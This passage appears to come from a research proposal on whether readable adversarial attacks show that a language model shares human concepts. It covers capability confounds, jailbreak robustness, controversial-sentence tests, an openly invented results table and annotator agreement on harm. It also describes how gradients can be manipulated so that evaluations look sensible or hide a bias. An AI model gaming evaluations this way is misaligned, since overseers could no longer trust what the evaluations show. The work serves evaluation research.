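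Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, was the strongest predictor of how well a model matched people. Concrete and typical concepts matched better than words with several meanings. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored lower than some open models with much weaker benchmark results, while fastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, did notably well. A good score on this test may therefore require little more than information about which words occur in similar contexts.

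Other measures can give different results. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026), models' ratings of sentences matched people's fairly well, but the pattern of similarities between sentences matched much less well, and people matched one another better than the models matched them. In *Language Models Largely Exhibit Human-like Constituent Ordering Preferences* (2025), 126 English speakers chose which of two word orders sounded more natural. Models without instruction tuning often came closer to their answers than instruction-tuned versions did, the reverse of the result for objects. Researchers testing readability should therefore choose several measures in advance, so that they can't report only the one that agrees with readability.

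### Separating concepts from capability

More capable models tend to match people better. In the study by Studdiford and colleagues, R² had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 0.74 with scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks. If more capable models also produced more readable attack texts, readability would predict alignment even if the two had no direct connection.

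Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) provide a way to check for this in *Safetywashing*. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, using the weighted combination of results on twelve capability benchmarks that best captures the differences between models. This score accounted for 70.8% of the variation. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on various safety tests.

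The correlation between robustness and capability depended on the kind of attack. Scores on three older tests, which use altered words or questions written to fool earlier models, had correlations of 0.46 to 0.82 with capability. For resistance to three kinds of jailbreak, the correlations were between −0.28 and −0.43, so more capable models tended to be somewhat easier to jailbreak. More capable models also tend to match people better, so capability could create a false link between robustness and human-like concepts in the older tests and hide a real one in the jailbreak tests.

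A partial correlation removes the part of a relationship that capability accounts for, provided the relationships are roughly linear. Let r be the correlation between readability and alignment, a the correlation between readability and capability, and b the correlation between alignment and capability. The partial correlation is

(r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Suppose r is 0.5 and b is 0.7. If a is also 0.7, the partial correlation is only 0.02, so readability adds almost no information beyond capability. If a is 0.2, the partial correlation is 0.51, so the link remains after controlling for capability.

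This correction works only for differences that someone has measured. Comparing two versions of the same model is safer, if both have had the same instruction tuning.

### Sentences that two models rate differently

Similarity scores show how a model arranges concepts but not where it draws their boundaries. Researchers studied these boundaries using images on which two networks confidently disagreed. Golan, Siegelman and colleagues applied the same idea to sentences in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023).

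The study compared nine models. Two count how often sequences of two or three words occur, two are recurrent networks, and five are transformers, the design behind most current language models. All nine assign a probability to any sequence of words, so the study tested whether they shared the human concept of a likely English sentence. The 100 participants, all native English speakers, were split into ten groups of ten, each with its own set of sentence pairs. For each pair, participants chose the sentence they would be more likely to encounter and rated their confidence.

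Some pairs consisted of natural sentences on which two models disagreed. To make synthetic sentences, a program started from a natural eight-word sentence n and replaced one word at a time, choosing from 29,157 words. It looked for a sentence s that

minimises log p(s | model 1), subject to log p(s | model 2) ≥ log p(n | model 2)

The new sentence is as improbable as possible under model 1 but at least as probable as the original under model 2. Starting from "Luke has a ton of experience with winning", the search produced "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys". GPT-2 gave this sentence a much lower probability than the original, but ELECTRA did not. Swapping the models' roles gave a second synthetic sentence.

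The researchers estimated the noise ceiling from the other people's majority answers, as Reznik and colleagues did for pictures. The table shows how often people agreed and how the models compared with this ceiling.

| Sentences in the pair | At least 9 of 10 people agreed | Result for the models |
|---|---|---|
| Two random natural sentences | 52.2% | No significant differences between models |
| Two natural sentences chosen for disagreement | 36.6% | All except GPT-2, RoBERTa and ELECTRA below the ceiling |
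| Two synthetic sentences | 60.0% | All except GPT-2 below the ceiling |
| A natural sentence and its synthetic version | 67.6% | All nine below the ceiling and below 50% |

If people had chosen at random, nine or more would have agreed on only about 2% of pairs. On random natural sentences, even the model that counts two-word sequences predicted people's choices quite well, so ordinary text hardly distinguished it from a transformer. When both sentences were synthetic, the two targeted models always disagreed, so the models' average agreement with people had to be 50%, as with the controversial images. The three weakest models fell far below that, and over the whole experiment GPT-2 matched people's choices most closely.

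The comparison of natural and synthetic sentences is the most informative about individual models, because its average result isn't fixed in advance. The model assigns the synthetic sentence at least as high a probability as the original, so if it shared people's sense of a likely sentence, people should choose the synthetic one at least half the time. They chose it less than half the time for every model. In one of the extreme failures, GPT-2 gave a higher probability to "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope" than to "You can reach his stories on an instant", but all ten people chose the second sentence.

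This method comes closest to a tested measure of shared concepts in language. Text attacks usually depend on unreliable rules for keeping the correct answer the same. Golan and colleagues needed no such rule, because their search looks only for disagreement between two models, and people then decide which model was right. Both models can still be wrong, as Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, one of the researchers, points out in a 2026 Zuckerman Institute interview, *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*.

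The method can also detect small differences between models. Golan and colleagues tested three transformers, each in two copies that differed only in how they calculated a sentence's probability. One calculation matched people's judgments slightly better on random sentences, but the other matched them much better on sentence pairs built to make the copies disagree. Comparing a language model before and after robust training would require this kind of sensitivity.

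No one has yet used the method for that comparison. The nine models are small by current standards, differ in training data as well as design, and were not chosen for differences in robustness. Judging whether a sentence is likely is also different from judging what it is about. Golan and colleagues suggest extending the method to sentiment classifiers and question-answering systems, using a strong language model to keep the sentences well formed. The sentences' fluency would then come from that language model, but this would not bias the result, because the test measures which classifier people agree with.

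### An experiment on harmless concepts

Harmless concepts suit a first test because models don't refuse to discuss them, so a failure of the model's refusal policy can't be mistaken for a flaw in its concepts. The experiment could train two versions of one language model on the same texts. During training, version A would receive random perturbations of its embeddings or internal activations, and version B would receive worst-case perturbations of the same size. Only pairs with nearly equal capability scores and clearly different robustness would be used in the next stage.

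Both versions would then classify short texts by topic, choosing from ten concepts such as dogs, bread and winter. For each concept, a search would start from random tokens and change them until the version being tested gave that concept a probability of 0.9. The search would not reward fluency, use another language model to suggest words, or include the concept's name in the text. The text length, search method and stopping point would be the same for both versions.

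People would see the texts in random order, without knowing where they came from, and guess the concept from the same ten options. Each option would be correct equally often, so someone who always answered "dog" would score 10%. The set would also include natural texts of the same length that don't name the concept, and strings of random tokens. The corrected score is

(accuracy − chance) / (accuracy on natural texts − chance)

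The figures in the table are invented.

| Source of the texts | Correct guesses | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 10% | 0 |
| Model A (ordinary) | 14% | 0.05 |
| Model B (robust) | 46% | 0.45 |
| Natural texts | 90% | 1 |

Model A's score is (14 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 0.05, and model B's is (46 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 0.45. With 100 texts per model and one guess for each, the standard errors would be about 3 percentage points for A and 5 for B. The test would not distinguish model A's texts from random tokens, but it would show a clear difference between the models.

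This result would show only that people can read more of the concept in B's texts. To test whether B's concepts are closer to human ones, experimenters would need to give both versions an odd-one-out test on concepts the searches had not used. They could also find texts that the two versions confidently assign to different concepts, and ask people to choose between the two answers. If B's boundaries were closer to people's, people would choose B's answer more than half the time.

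One pair of models would not be enough, because any two versions could differ by chance. Suppose we tested ten independent pairs. If readability and alignment were unrelated, the version with more readable attacks would also be the better aligned one in at least nine pairs only about 1% of the time.

### Results that would count against the measure

Readability would fail as a measure of shared concepts if B's texts were more readable than A's in nearly every pair, but people sided with A as often as with B, and B's odd-one-out choices were no closer to people's. It would also fail if it predicted alignment only before controlling for capability, or only for the concepts used to develop the test. Such a failure is plausible given the results for images, where Reznik and colleagues compared 17 networks and found no sign that people agreed more with the more robust ones.

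Finding no difference would mean little if the alignment tests were too weak to detect one. Experimenters could check the tests by running them on two models that should differ, such as the same model with and without instruction tuning. Given the results of Studdiford and colleagues, the instruction-tuned version should score higher on the odd-one-out test.

If B's texts were no more readable than A's, the experiment would be evidence against the claim that robustness makes attacks more sensible. Readability could still track shared concepts among models that differ in other ways.

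### Where the readability could come from instead

Whether a vision network seems to share people's invariances can depend on the rule a search uses to choose inputs, and the same could happen with text. Using the same search on both models removes the most obvious source of bias, but a search that follows gradients may still work better on one model and reach sensible words there before it runs out of time. Repeating the experiment with a search that uses only the models' answers would show whether the difference between the models persists.

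The list of options also affects how informative a correct guess is. If a text contains the word "canine", almost anyone can pick "dog" from a list that includes "bread" and "winter". Almost any language model will have learned that association, so the guess would reveal little about the boundary of the model's concept of "dog". Options such as "wolf", "fox" and "husky" would make the test harder, but people would probably also score lower on the natural texts, so the corrected score needs a new ceiling for each list.

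Readers can find meaning in a jumble of words, especially if they know what to look for. The researchers who marked the important tokens in optimised prompts had already seen what each prompt made the model write. Using guessers who haven't seen the output prevents this, but agreement between them still doesn't prove that they recognised anything. Reznik and colleagues describe some of their pictures as ambiguous or hard to describe, yet people who had to choose between two labels mostly chose the same one. Asking some participants to name the concept without a list of labels would help separate recognition from a shared guess.

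Careless answers can distort the results too. Golan and colleagues included twelve trials in which people chose between a natural sentence and the same words in random order. They replaced the 21 participants who got more than one of these wrong.

### When developers train for readability

If developers began to reward models for readable gradients or attacks, the measure could improve while the concepts stayed the same. Gradients are especially easy to change in this way. The gradients of raw class scores can change without affecting any answer, and Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, showed that the gradient of the loss can also change greatly while the loss barely does. Their example adds a tiny, rapid ripple

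ε · sin(mx)

to the loss. This never changes the loss by more than ε, but it can change the gradient by up to mε in each entry. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, that is up to 10 per entry.

The ripple weakens the argument that adversarial training determines the gradient of the loss. A ripple that changes the loss by at most 0.001 at every input also changes the worst loss within any threat model by at most 0.001, so the training objective would barely change. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a ripple. Averaging the gradient over nearby inputs would largely remove its effect, because each wave is much shorter than one step of pixel brightness.

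Srinivas and Fleuret also changed readability through training. They treated the raw score for a class as an unscaled log-probability of the picture within that class, so its gradient estimates the gradient of the true log-probability, which is called the "score" in statistics. They then trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, to make this estimate fit the data better or worse. The last column of the table shows how often a separate network correctly labelled pictures made by following each network's gradients from random inputs.

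| Additional training | Accuracy | Generated pictures labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Gradients closer to the score | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Penalty on gradient size | 76.60% | 80.07% |
| Gradients further from the score | 74.87% | 16.40% |

The gradients looked most meaningful in the networks with the penalty or with gradients closer to the score, and noisiest in the network with gradients further from it. Accuracy differed by a few percentage points, while readability differed greatly. But the networks did not give identical answers, and those with readable gradients were also more robust to noise, so some of the difference in readability may reflect real changes in behaviour.

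*Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* altered a text model's gradients while changing its behaviour much less. It merged a sentiment classifier with a second network that supplied misleading gradients but gave every class about the same score, so 99% of the answers stayed the same. In the version aimed at common words such as "the", one of those words had the largest gradient score in 97.2% of sentences, up from 13.9%.

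The change also led HotFlip to start by replacing irrelevant common words when it attacked the merged model, and it needed more replacements to change the model's answer. Attacks on two classifiers that agreed on nearly every test sentence therefore differed in how much sense they made, so readability would be a misleading measure here. The researchers made the gradients misleading, but a developer could presumably use the same method to make them look sensible.

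They also showed that the technique can hide a real fault. A classifier that distinguished surgeons from physicians was trained on biographies in which gender strongly predicted the profession. Its gradients gave pronouns such as "he" and "her" 15% more importance than the average word. After the merger, they gave pronouns 56% less importance than average, though the bias remained.

Search methods that ignore gradients would be harder to fool in this way, because they use only the model's answers. But developers could still train on the texts these methods find, so evaluators would need to keep some concepts and search methods secret and use alignment tests that played no part in training. Training for readability could still be worthwhile, since it made some image classifiers more robust, but the readability score would no longer be independent evidence about the model's concepts.

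### Whether people agree on what is harmful

For the concept "dog", natural texts can provide a clear human ceiling. Safety researchers care more about concepts such as "harmful", on which people agree less. *DisaBench* (2026), a test of how language models treat disabled people, asked pairs of annotators to label 525 responses as harmful or safe. They disagreed on 143, or 27.2%. A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa,

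κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

which has the same form as the corrected score, with perfect agreement as the ceiling. Kappa averaged only 0.31, even though the annotators agreed on almost 73% of the responses. Together the two figures imply a chance agreement of roughly 60%, as one would expect when most responses are safe. A fifth person settled the disputed cases and called 57 harmful and 86 safe.

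Agreement can be much higher on other material. For ratings of harm, *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) reports about 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. *DisaBench* reports 0.63 on the same measure when annotators judged prompts instead of responses. A ceiling measured on one set of requests may therefore not apply to another.

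The ceiling may depend on who is judging. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared how members of a targeted group and outsiders rated the toxicity of the same content. Outsiders gave lower ratings than group members to content about Asian people and higher ratings to content about Black people, women and LGBTQ+ people. A model could match one set of judges almost perfectly and still disagree often with the other, so researchers need to specify whose concept a score measures.

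*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes three causes of disagreement about what is safe: mistakes in following the task, unclear rules and differences in values. Better instructions can reduce the first two, but averaging over people with different values produces a standard that perhaps none of them holds. Experimenters could restore a high ceiling by limiting the test to requests on which nearly everyone agrees. But this would exclude many disputed cases, such as dangerous questions in hypothetical scenarios, a common form of jailbreak.
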